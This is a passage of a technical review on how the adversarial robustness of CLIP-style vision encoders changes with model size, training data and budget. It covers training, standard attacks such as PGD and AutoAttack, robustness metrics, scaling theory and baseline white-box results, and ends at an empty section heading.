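# Adversarial robustness of CLIP-style vision encoders as models and training data grow

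## CLIP-style encoders, their scaling, and how robustness is measured

A CLIP-style vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It trains alongside a text network on images and captions collected from the web, and the two learn to give similar vectors to an image and its caption. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Image search, text-to-image generators and chatbots that accept images use encoders of this kind, and most developers download a pretrained one instead of training their own.

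An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An optimisation procedure chooses the alteration, which is usually too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural image classifiers are vulnerable to such images, and CLIP-style encoders are too. Larger encoders and larger datasets have steadily raised accuracy on ordinary photographs. It is much less clear whether they also make an encoder harder to fool, partly because people mean different things by "larger" and "robust".

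### Training and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, described the original training procedure. It works on batches of N images with their N captions. The image encoder and the text encoder each produce a vector for every item, a linear layer maps both kinds of vector into one shared space, and a normalisation step scales each vector to length one. Call the results $u_i$ for image i and $v_j$ for caption j. Their dot product $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. A batch contains N true pairs and N² − N false ones, and the contrastive loss is low when the true pairs have the highest similarities:

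$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for image i out of all N captions, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for caption i. The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, sets how much a small gap in similarity counts. Suppose the right caption has similarity 0.30 and a wrong one 0.25. At τ = 0.07, the starting value, the right caption gets about twice the weight of the wrong one. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, it gets about 148 times the weight.

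OpenAI trained the original CLIP models on 400 million image-text pairs, in batches of 32,768, for 32 passes through the data. The only augmentation was a random square crop. Neither the loss nor the training procedure accounts for how $u_i$ changes when someone slightly alters the pixels of image i, so any robustness a standard encoder has to such changes is a by-product.

After training, the two encoders can label images from a dataset on which nobody trained them. This is zero-shot classification. For each class c, the user writes the class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the sentence through the text encoder, which gives a vector $w_c$. In practice people average over many templates (80 for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes) and rescale the average to length one. The prediction for an image x is the class whose vector is most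 similar to the image's own:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \; w_c \cdot u(x)$$

Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier on the image features, with weights that come from the text encoder instead of from labelled examples. The boundary between classes a and b is the flat surface where $(w_a - w_b)\cdot u = 0$. An attacker who can alter only the image cannot change this linear layer, so they have to alter the image in a way that makes the image encoder move u(x) across one of these boundaries. The temperature does not affect the prediction, since dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, but it does affect the gradients that an attack follows.

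### Encoder size, patch size, pairs and samples seen

Most of these image encoders are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that let each patch draw on every other. The size of the stack is given by a letter, and the appendix of *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), by Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, lists the dimensions: B ("base") has 12 layers of width 768, L ("large") has 24 of width 1,024, H ("huge") has 32 of width 1,280, g has 40 of width 1,408, and G has 48 of width 1,664. OpenCLIP, the open-source code base behind many of the public models, calls its G model "bigG" to distinguish it from g.

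The image encoder has about 87 million parameters at size B, 304 million at L and 632 million at H. For g and bigG, the same appendix gives only the totals for the image and text networks together, 1.37 and 2.54 billion. The text networks of H and g have the same dimensions, so subtracting that network's parameters from g's total leaves about 1.0 billion for its image encoder. A similar estimate gives roughly 1.8 billion for bigG.

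In a model name such as ViT-B/32, the number after the slash is the side length of a patch in pixels. ViT-B/32 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 49 patches, B/16 into 196, and L/14 into 256. B/16 has nearly the same number of parameters as B/32, but its smaller patches mean it needs four times as many operations per image. Comparing the two therefore tests the effect of patch size, even if B/16 is called the "larger model".

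"Data size" is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of pairs in the dataset or the number of samples seen, which counts a pair each time it is used in training. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs for 32 passes, which makes 12.8 billion samples seen. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained their largest model on 5.4 billion pairs for 86 billion samples seen, about 16 passes.

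The effect of dataset size on accuracy can depend on how many samples the model sees in training. Cherti and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on LAION-400M and on the larger LAION-2B, two open datasets from the non-profit LAION. At 13 billion samples seen, the larger dataset gave slightly lower ImageNet accuracy, 62.5% against 63.2%. It gave higher accuracy only at 34 billion, 66.5% against 64.1%. A robustness study that records only the number of image-text pairs in the dataset would miss any such dependence on samples seen.

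A checkpoint is one released set of trained weights. The main families differ in where their image-caption pairs come from. DataComp-1B and DFN are heavily filtered web collections. MetaCLIP is Meta's method for balancing web data by caption text, and Perception Encoder uses data curated that way. Google trained SigLIP on WebLI, its private collection. SigLIP is a variant that scores each image-caption pair separately instead of ranking a whole batch. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the size and accuracy figures for DataComp-1B. The accuracy column gives zero-shot accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images for the encoder named in brackets; input resolutions differ.

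| Family | Image-encoder parameters | Pairs in dataset | ImageNet accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViTs) | 0.09B to 0.30B | 400M | 75.5% (L/14) | Cherti and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP on LAION-400M | 0.09B to 0.30B | 400M | 73.9% (L/14) | Cherti and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP on LAION-2B | 0.09B to about 1.0B; bigG about 1.8B | 2.32B | 78.0% (H/14) | Cherti and colleagues |
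| DataComp-1B | 0.30B | 1.4B | 79.2% (L/14) | Nezhurina and colleagues |
| DFN | 0.6B | 5B | 84.3% (H/14, 378 px) | Bolya and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder (MetaCLIP curation) | 0.09B to 1.9B | 5.4B | 85.4% (G, 448 px) | Bolya and colleagues |
| SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on WebLI | 0.1B to 1.1B | 10B | 85.0% (SigLIP 2 g, 384 px) | Bolya and colleagues |
| EVA-CLIP | up to 17.5B | 2B | 83.8% (18B model, 224 px) | Bolya and colleagues |

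Some training datasets are larger than any in the table. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Xray-Visual Models*, trained a 2-billion-parameter encoder at Meta on Facebook and Instagram posts. They report "over 15 billion" image-text pairs in one place and approximately 10 billion in another.

### What scale is known to improve

*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the LAION study, is the reference point for clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. Cherti and colleagues trained three encoders (B/32, B/16 and L/14) on 80 million, 400 million and 2.32 billion image-text pairs, for 3, 13 and 34 billion samples seen, and added one H/14 and one g/14. Total compute C is the number of operations per sample times the number of samples. They took the best model at each level of compute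 and fitted a power law to its zero-shot error, $E = \beta C^{\alpha}$. On ImageNet, α was −0.11 for the LAION models, so ten times the compute multiplies the error by about 0.78. For OpenAI's models α was −0.16, a factor of 0.69. The OpenAI fit uses only three encoders, which is few for fitting a curve. Still, the architectures were identical and the training procedures largely matched, and Cherti and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data.

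Cherti and colleagues fitted the same law to natural distribution shift, meaning images that differ from ImageNet's in ways nobody optimised to fool a model. Their five test sets contain freshly collected photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, household objects in odd positions, and hard photographs. Here α was −0.13 for the LAION models and −0.24 for OpenAI's. Their appendix reports that, on LAION-2B at 34 billion samples, moving from B/32 to H/14 raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.5% to 78.0% and average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 52.5% to 71.1%. This halved the gap between the two, from 14 points to 7. Papers often call one of the five sets, ImageNet-A, "ImageNet Adversarial", but it consists of unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. The rise there from 25% to 59% is impressive, but it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker. The gains in "robustness"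 reported in model releases are usually gains on this family of tests.

Later work found that performance also depends on data quality and on matching model size to the amount of data. Nezhurina and colleagues replaced the plain power law with one that levels off at an irreducible error. Fitted on smaller runs, it predicted 79.6% accuracy for an L/14 after 12.8 billion samples of DataComp-1B, close to the measured 79.2%. The same architecture reached only 75.2% when trained on 34 billion samples of LAION-2B, so filtering evidently helped more than the additional training. In *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, Li, Xie and Cubuk (2024) similarly found that training on the 40% of 3.4 billion English pairs whose images and texts matched best gave a better model than training on the full set. They also found that with fewer than 100 million samples, the large encoder did worst of the ViTs they tried.

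Beyond 10 billion image-text pairs, more data barely improves ImageNet accuracy. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) held samples seen at 100 billion and varied the number of distinct pairs. Their H/14 model had an ImageNet error of 29.6% with 1 billion pairs, 25.6% with 10 billion and 24.9% with 100 billion, though its recognition of objects and places from under-represented regions kept improving. Bolya and colleagues instead fixed the data at 2.3 billion pairs, kept the computing budget constant, and changed only training details such as batch size, augmentation and final resolution. Most changes helped more on shifted images than on ImageNet itself. Raising the final resolution to 336 pixels added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on the average of six test sets, including ImageNet.

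### Attacks and budgets

A threat model states what an attacker knows and may change. In the usual one for image classifiers, the attacker may alter every colour value of every pixel, each by at most a budget ε. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the permitted images form a small box around the original x, the ε-ball in the ℓ∞ norm:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \max_k |x'_k - x_k| \le \varepsilon,\;\; 0 \le x'_k \le 1\}$$

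Researchers write ε as a fraction of the 0–255 scale on which image files store colours. At ε = 4/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. In this report, *standard budgets* are those from 2/255 to 8/255, and *tiny budgets* are those of 1/255 or less.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change to the image on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes it also fools the target. The basic white-box method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows against a zero-shot classifier.

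1. Start from the original image, usually with random noise inside the ε-ball.
2. Compute the scores $w_c \cdot u(x)/\tau$ for all classes, and from them the cross-entropy loss ℓ, which is high when the true class gets a low probability.
3. Work out, by backpropagation through the image encoder, whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The text vectors stay fixed.
4. Move every value by a step η in the direction that raises the loss.
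5. Clip any value that has left the ε-ball or the valid range, then return to step 2, typically for ten to a hundred rounds.

In one line, with Π for the clipping and y for the true class:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x^{(k)}, y)\right)$$

With a badly chosen step size or too few iterations, PGD can miss adversarial changes to an image, making the model look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published Auto-PGD (APGD) in 2020 to address this. APGD starts with a large step size, adds momentum, and stores the best point found so far. It checks progress at set intervals, and if too few steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point.

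AutoAttack, from the same paper, runs four attacks on each image and counts the model as robust on that image if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other targets specific wrong classes with a loss built from ratios of score differences. The ratio cancels the temperature τ, which is useful for CLIP-style encoders because a low τ can make the cross-entropy gradient very small on confident predictions. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified point. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores and no gradients.

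### Three ways to count

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the attack. If clean accuracy is A and attack success rate is S, robust accuracy is A × (1 − S).

The third measure, the minimum adversarial distance r(x), has no fixed budget. It is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image x, or zero if the model already misclassifies it. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with r(x) greater than ε. The size of the change found by a successful attack is an upper bound on r(x), since a smaller change might also work. Measured robust accuracy is also an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed on images where the one used failed. Weak attacks therefore inflate both measurements.

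Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two models in opposite orders. In the following example, the attack results are invented, but the encoders' clean accuracies of 78% and 66% are about those of the H/14 and B/32 trained on LAION-2B. Out of 1,000 images, the large encoder classifies 780 correctly and the attack flips 468 of them, a success rate of 60%. That leaves 312 correct, a robust accuracy of 31.2%. The small encoder classifies 660 correctly and the attack flips 363, a success rate of 55%, which leaves 297 correct, or 29.7%. The large encoder is therefore more robust by robust accuracy but less robust by attack success rate.

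Robust accuracy and attack success rate are both valid measures, but the choice between them matters a good deal when studying scale. Scale raises clean accuracy, which can raise robust accuracy even if the model is no better at resisting attacks. Success rate avoids this by counting only images the model classified correctly before the attack, but it introduces a different bias. The additional images that a larger encoder classifies correctly are likely to be hard ones, close to a class boundary and easy to flip, and the smaller encoder is not tested on them. The cleanest fix is to compare both models on images that both classify correctly, but few studies do so.

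### What changes from one checkpoint to the next

These encoders differ in network size, amount of data, and recipe, which is everything else about pretraining, including the source and filtering of the pairs, the loss, the initialisation, the resolution and the schedule. Released checkpoints seldom differ in only one of the three. EVA-CLIP-18B, the largest encoder in the table, belongs to a line of models whose image encoders start from earlier training on masked images, as *EVA* (2022) describes. Within that line, *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) reports that ImageNet accuracy rises from 78.5% for a g/14 model to 83.8% at 18 billion parameters. Yet in the comparison by Bolya and colleagues, the L version of Perception Encoder reaches 83.5% with about one-sixtieth of the parameters. That L model saw more distinct pairs, used a higher resolution, and learned in its final stage from a 1.9-billion-parameter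 version of Perception Encoder. *TIPSv2* (2026) adds two self-supervised losses, computed from images alone, to the contrastive loss.

Resolution also affects attacks directly. A 448-pixel encoder has four times as many input values as a 224-pixel one, and the attacker can change each by the full budget. If a newer and larger checkpoint withstands an attack better than an older one, the difference could come from its size, its data or its training recipe. The LAION grid comes closest to a controlled experiment because its architectures are fixed and its datasets all came from the same collection procedure, but it was built to study clean accuracy.

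## What theory predicts about size, data and distance

An image's distance from being misclassified depends on how far the correct class leads the others and how quickly small pixel changes can erase that lead. Clean accuracy measures neither, so an encoder can become much more accurate while this distance stays the same.

### Margin over gradient

Write $s_c(x) = w_c \cdot u(x)$ for the score of class c. If the model classifies image x correctly as class y, and b is the class with the next-highest score, the margin is $m(x) = s_y(x) - s_b(x)$. The model gets the image wrong once the margin drops below zero. Suppose an attacker adds $\delta_k$ to colour value k. For small changes the margin responds almost linearly:

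$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_k g_k \delta_k, \qquad g_k = \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_k}$$

Each $\delta_k$ can be at most ε in size. The attacker does the most damage by moving every value the full ε against the sign of its gradient, $\delta_k = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)$. Every term in the sum then lowers the margin, and the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the ℓ1 norm $\lVert\nabla m\rVert_1$. The margin reaches zero when

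$$r(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert_1}$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, make the same argument using the training loss instead of the margin. They point out that the effects of the pixel changes add up in an attack but mostly cancel in random noise. A 224×224-pixel input image has 150,528 colour values. If the gradient entries were all about the same size, random changes of ±ε would typically move the margin about 388 times less (the square root of 150,528) than optimised changes of the same size.

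With a margin of 0.05 and a distance of 0.5/255, the gradient's ℓ1 norm must be about 25, or an average of 0.00017 per colour value. Changing a single value from zero to full brightness would reduce the margin by about one three-hundredth, but moving all of them by half a step on the 0–255 scale is enough to change the label.

The formula is an estimate because the gradient can change between x and the boundary, and the nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up. Replacing the gradient at x with the largest gradient norm anywhere the attacker can reach gives a guaranteed lower bound on r(x). *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two published estimators, CLEVER and linearized robustness, that also use margins and gradients.

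The linear approximation is easier to trust at 0.5/255 than at 8/255. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked it on small convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They attacked the networks with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255. The average gradient norm predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly across several training methods. Those networks had seven layers and no attention, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for CLIP-style encoders.

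### Why accuracy can rise while the ratio stays put

Scaling up the model or training data increases an input's distance to the decision boundary only if it raises the ratio of the margin to the gradient norm. Clean accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin.

If a larger encoder responds twice as strongly to every feature that separates two classes, the margin and the gradient both double, and the distance to the boundary stays the same. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about classifiers in general. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant changes no predictions, so you can't determine the distance to the boundary from the steepness of the scores alone. Dividing by the temperature τ is a rescaling of this kind. CLIP vectors have unit length, so training can't lengthen them, but it can still spread the images' vectors further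 apart, which increases both the margin and the gradient.

A larger encoder gets more images right, and these extra images tend to lie close to a decision boundary. Including them can lower the average distance to the boundary among correct images, even if the distance for every other image stays the same.

Sometimes the ratio gets worse as accuracy improves. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept training after the training loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy still rose slightly, but the gradients on test images grew considerably and robustness fell. The gradients on training images shrank, so someone who measured only those would have concluded that robustness was improving.

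The contrastive loss puts no direct limit on the gradient. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows that if an encoder's contrastive loss stays low on attacked images, its average error on attacked images in later classification tasks is bounded. But training on unaltered pairs does nothing to keep that loss low, so the guarantee is of little use for a standard CLIP-style encoder.

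### One shift seen at several budgets

Suppose now that scale does lengthen distances. How large the improvement looks depends heavily on the budget. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measured encoder. Among the images a model classifies correctly, let the distances follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the median be 0.25/255 and the spread 0.6 in natural logarithms. The share of correct images that survive a perfect attack at budget ε is then

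$$P(r > \varepsilon) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/\text{median})}{0.6}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose a larger encoder doubles every distance, so that the median becomes 0.5/255.

| Budget | Survivors, median 0.25/255 | Survivors, median 0.5/255 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 0.5/255 | 12% | 50% | 38 |
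| 1/255 | 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 2/255 | 0.03% | 1% | 1 |
| 4/255 | 0.0002% | 0.03% | 0.03 |

The gain peaks between the two medians, at about 0.35/255, where the share of survivors rises from 28% to 72%. Accurate tests of the same two encoders can therefore lead to different conclusions about scale, depending on the distance tested. Someone testing at 0.35/255 would report a large improvement. At 4/255, with a thousand correctly classified images for each encoder, they would most likely find no survivors for either and conclude that scale has no effect.

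Reporting ratios instead of points is misleading in the opposite direction. At 2/255, the number of images that survive grows about fortyfold, which looks better than any result in the first two rows, but 99% of the images still fail. For half of the correctly classified images to survive at 4/255, the median would have to double four times from 0.25/255.

The lower rows depend much more on the assumed spread than the upper rows do. If the spread were 1.0 instead of 0.6, the share surviving at 2/255 would rise from 2% to 8%. Robust accuracy at a standard budget could therefore be near zero even if the median has really shifted, though near-zero accuracy isn't evidence of that shift.

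### Parameters and smooth fitting

The best-known theoretical argument that size should help comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples, each with d input values. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output changes per unit of (Euclidean) movement in the input. Let σ² be the noise level, the part of the squared error that no predictor could remove on new data. If the model's training error is below σ² by an amount κ, then with high probability

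$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the data at all takes roughly n parameters. With that many, the constant must be at least of order √d. Keeping it at a fixed size, however large d gets, takes roughly nd parameters.

The proof is a counting argument, easiest to see when the labels are random coin flips. It assumes that the high-dimensional inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of them stay close to their average almost everywhere. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can then rarely take the value +1 on many inputs and −1 on many others, so its chance of matching all n random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with p parameters contains about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms. For any of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least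 about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

The theorem assumes that the data distribution satisfies isoperimetry (or is a mixture of distributions that each do), that the parameters are of moderate size, and that the labels contain real noise. It covers squared error and Euclidean distance, though Bubeck and Sellke expect a version to hold for ℓ∞. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) explains that this removes the factor d, so the lower bound for arbitrary bounded data is only of order √(n/p). If photographs are far from isoperimetric, the law may require far fewer parameters than nd.

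Under the law, a model needs enough parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, but having enough doesn't guarantee a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth fit with about nd parameters exists by placing a small bump on every training point, but this construction doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a fit. Peter cites a result by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which are networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. By their measure of sensitivity, such models remain non-robust however large they get.

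Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to ImageNet, in a passage they call highly speculative. They took the effective dimension of the images to be a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values and arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters. For LAION-2B, which has 2.32 billion pairs, the same calculation gives about 90 billion parameters if the effective dimension is 40, one published estimate for ImageNet, and close to 5 trillion if it is 2,000. The lower figure is some fifty times the size of bigG's image encoder.

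The law may well not apply to these encoders. It holds regardless of how a model was trained, including without attacked images, but only if the model fits its training data below the noise level. Web captions are very noisy, since many different captions could accompany the same photograph, and most CLIP-style encoders have fewer parameters than training pairs. ViT-B/32 on LAION-2B has one image-encoder parameter for every 27 pairs, so it probably leaves most of the noise unfitted. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model that stops at the noise level is not subject to the bound. The law more plausibly applies to EVA-CLIP-18B, which has almost nine parameters per pair.

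The theorem also assumes a loss computed separately for each example, while CLIP's contrastive loss compares every item with the rest of its batch. Peter extends the law to models that output vectors, as CLIP's encoders do, but his version still uses squared error.

A large Lipschitz constant does not imply that real photographs lie close to the decision boundary. The constant measures the steepest place anywhere in the input space, and a model could be much less steep around every real photograph. Von Berg and colleagues bound the distance itself for classifiers. They show that, under mild regularity conditions and for large d, a classifier that fits its training data better than any classifier in its class can fit new data must have an average Euclidean distance to the boundary of at most order √(p/(nd)). Size is again necessary for robustness, but they leave open whether it is sufficient.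 The theorem also requires p to be at least n, so it does not apply to most of the encoders considered here.

Their experiments are small but relevant, because width alone produced the measured effect. They trained fully connected networks of 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, to at least 99% training accuracy, and used attacks to estimate the distances. The average distance grew with width, then levelled off. By contrast, the experiment that Bubeck and Sellke compared with their law used networks trained on attacked images.

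### More samples in a simple data model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied data instead of parameters in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their main model has two classes. An example x has d coordinates and equals +θ or −θ, depending on its class, plus Gaussian noise. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$, which is much larger than the signal when d is large. Yet a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy, because a classifier can add up weak evidence from all d coordinates.

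Robustness takes more data. If the attacker can move each of the $d$ coordinates by up to $\varepsilon$, in units of that per-coordinate signal, about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples suffice. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm does about as badly as guessing.

The margin-over-gradient formula, which is exact for a linear classifier, shows where the √d comes from. The classifier in the positive result simply averages the n training examples, with the sign flipped for one class, and uses the average as its weight vector. The margin on a new example is about d. Each weight contains signal of size 1 and leftover noise of size $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. While the noise dominates, the weights' absolute values sum to about $d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, so

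$$r \approx \frac{d}{d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{d^{1/4}}$$

Setting r equal to ε and solving for n gives $n = \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. In this regime, quadrupling the data doubles the distance, even though clean accuracy is above 99% from the first example. For d = 150,528 and ignoring constants, one example gives a distance of about a twentieth of the signal, and about 388 examples give the full signal. Beyond that, the noise in the weights no longer matters, and more data barely increases the distance.

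Any learner needs at least as many samples as the lower bound, even if it trains on attacked images. The averaging classifier shows that this number is also sufficient, up to the logarithm, but only in this model. That classifier trains without attacked images, so plain data alone can in principle lengthen distances, which is encouraging for CLIP-style training. However, the proof does not cover deep networks trained with a contrastive loss, and photographs do not follow the two-Gaussian distribution it assumes.

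Schmidt and colleagues also study a second model, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, as in a black-and-white image. Linear classifiers again need many more samples to become robust, but adding a threshold that rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 eliminates the need for extra samples. The amount of data needed for robustness therefore depends on the kind of images and the architecture as well as the budget.

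At a fixed model size, the two theories predict opposite effects from more data. In Bubeck and Sellke's formula, more data makes the model steeper because it has more noisy labels to memorise. In the Gaussian model, more data averages out the noise in the weights. CLIP-style training uses noisy captions and more image-caption pairs than parameters, so it looks closer to averaging than to memorising. This is a reason to expect more data to improve robustness somewhat, though the theory doesn't predict by how much.

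### Gradients and image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived a third prediction, which applies to networks at initialisation and does not depend on the number of parameters. For example, a single neuron might take all d colour values as input. Its weights are normally drawn with variance 1/d, so that the size of the output does not depend on d. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the gradient norm, which is the sum of the d absolute weights, is about √d. Because the gradient norm grows with d while the output stays the same size, the distance shrinks like 1/√d.

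They proved that the same holds through many layers, for fully connected and convolutional networks with the common ReLU activation. The gradient norm depends only on input size because depth and width cancel out. Going from 224 to 448 pixels per side quadruples d and should halve the distances, the reverse of the shift in the table above.

The result also held after training. CIFAR-10 images were enlarged from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and networks with equal numbers of parameters were trained on each version. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradient norm grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Training on attacked images weakened the effect, and strong enough training of this kind removed it.

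For a network to stay robust at a fixed perturbation budget per pixel as images get larger, its gradient entries must, to first order, shrink at least as fast as 1/d. Standard initialisation makes them shrink only as 1/√d. The theorem gives no sufficient condition for robustness. It describes networks at initialisation, so it applies whether or not they will be trained contrastively. Its application to ViTs is less certain because it doesn't cover residual connections, which every ViT has. Attention also mixes patches by weighted averaging, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average pooling dampens gradients, so a ViT's vulnerability may grow more slowly with resolution than √d.

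### A geometric account tested on CLIP

Recent theory seldom deals with contrastive encoders directly, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied one, a CLIP ViT-B/32, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They examined the set of all images whose similarity to a given caption is at least 0.6, about twice what an ordinary matching photograph reaches. They sampled from this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the similarity passed the threshold. The samples varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the same kind of scene. A caption of random letters gave the same result.

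A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, which would explain why distances are so short. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, Salvatore and colleagues show that the expected squared distance from a random point to the region falls steadily as the region's dimension rises. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. The researchers conclude that lowering the dimension is probably necessary for robustness.

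The class regions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet had over 130,000 dimensions, so CLIP's far larger training set had not produced regions of noticeably lower dimension. This comparison is rough because the two thresholds differ. Part of the dimension may also come from the sampling method, since every sample starts as independent noise and hardly has to move if the region is nearby. Salvatore and colleagues did not compare CLIP encoders of different sizes, so their account explains short distances but does not predict how fast they should grow with scale.

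## White-box attacks at standard budgets

Undefended CLIP-style encoders give almost no correct answers under strong white-box attacks at 2/255 or more, whether they have 87 million parameters or about a billion. Most of the evidence comes from papers about defences, which usually report attacks on the unmodified encoder as a baseline. These baselines cover several encoder sizes.

### Three sizes under one attack

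*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest comparison of model sizes, although it is mainly about hardening CLIP's text encoder against changed characters in a sentence. The paper also reports attacks on the image encoders of three public models, using the two versions of APGD from AutoAttack at 2/255 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 76.4% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 77.2% for OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 and 77.8% for OpenCLIP's ViT-g/14, and robust accuracy was 0.0% for all three.

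The three models differ in more than size. OpenAI trained the L/14 on 400 million private image-text pairs, while the H/14 and g/14 were trained on LAION-2B. The checkpoint names give 32 billion samples seen for the H/14 and 12 billion for the g/14. From L to g, the image encoder grows about threefold, the dataset grows nearly sixfold, and the source of the pairs changes. Any difference in scores would therefore be hard to attribute to one cause. This is less of a problem here because all three models scored zero. The test could have missed a large benefit from size only if something else about the two larger checkpoints cancelled it almost completely.

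Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not say in their description of the set-up how many ImageNet images they attacked. Their clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher than the published figure for the L/14 and 0.8 points lower for the H/14. A random sample of about a thousand images would easily produce differences of that size, but different text templates could too.

The paper does give the sample size for 13 further datasets, which is 1,000 random images each. These datasets include car models, aircraft, flowers, pets, textures, satellite images and sketches. Under attack, the L/14 classified no images correctly on any of them. The H/14 classified three correctly on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100, the g/14 classified one and two, and both models scored zero on the rest. Average clean accuracy over the same datasets was 71.6% for the L/14, 77.9% for the H/14 and 76.9% for the g/14. The two larger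 models therefore gained five or six points on clean images, with essentially no gain under attack.

Five images withstood the attack on the H/14 and none did on the L/14, which is weak evidence of a trend. If the two encoders were equally robust, all five would fall on the same encoder by chance about one time in 16. The H/14's robust accuracy is also too low to be useful, at 0.04% (five of 13,000 images).

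A robust accuracy of zero is also much worse than guessing. PCAM, one of the 13 datasets, has only two classes, tissue with a tumour and tissue without, so random guessing would get about half the images right. The attack reduced accuracy to zero because the attacker knows the correct answer and alters every image to move the prediction away from it. When robust accuracy is zero, the attack success rate is 100% whatever the clean accuracy was, so the two measures can't rank the encoders in opposite orders here.

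To test where the weakness lies, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also paired each unmodified image encoder with a text encoder they had hardened. Robust accuracy on ImageNet remained 0.0% at all three sizes. This is unsurprising, since the attacker can target the new class boundaries.

### Other encoders and larger budgets

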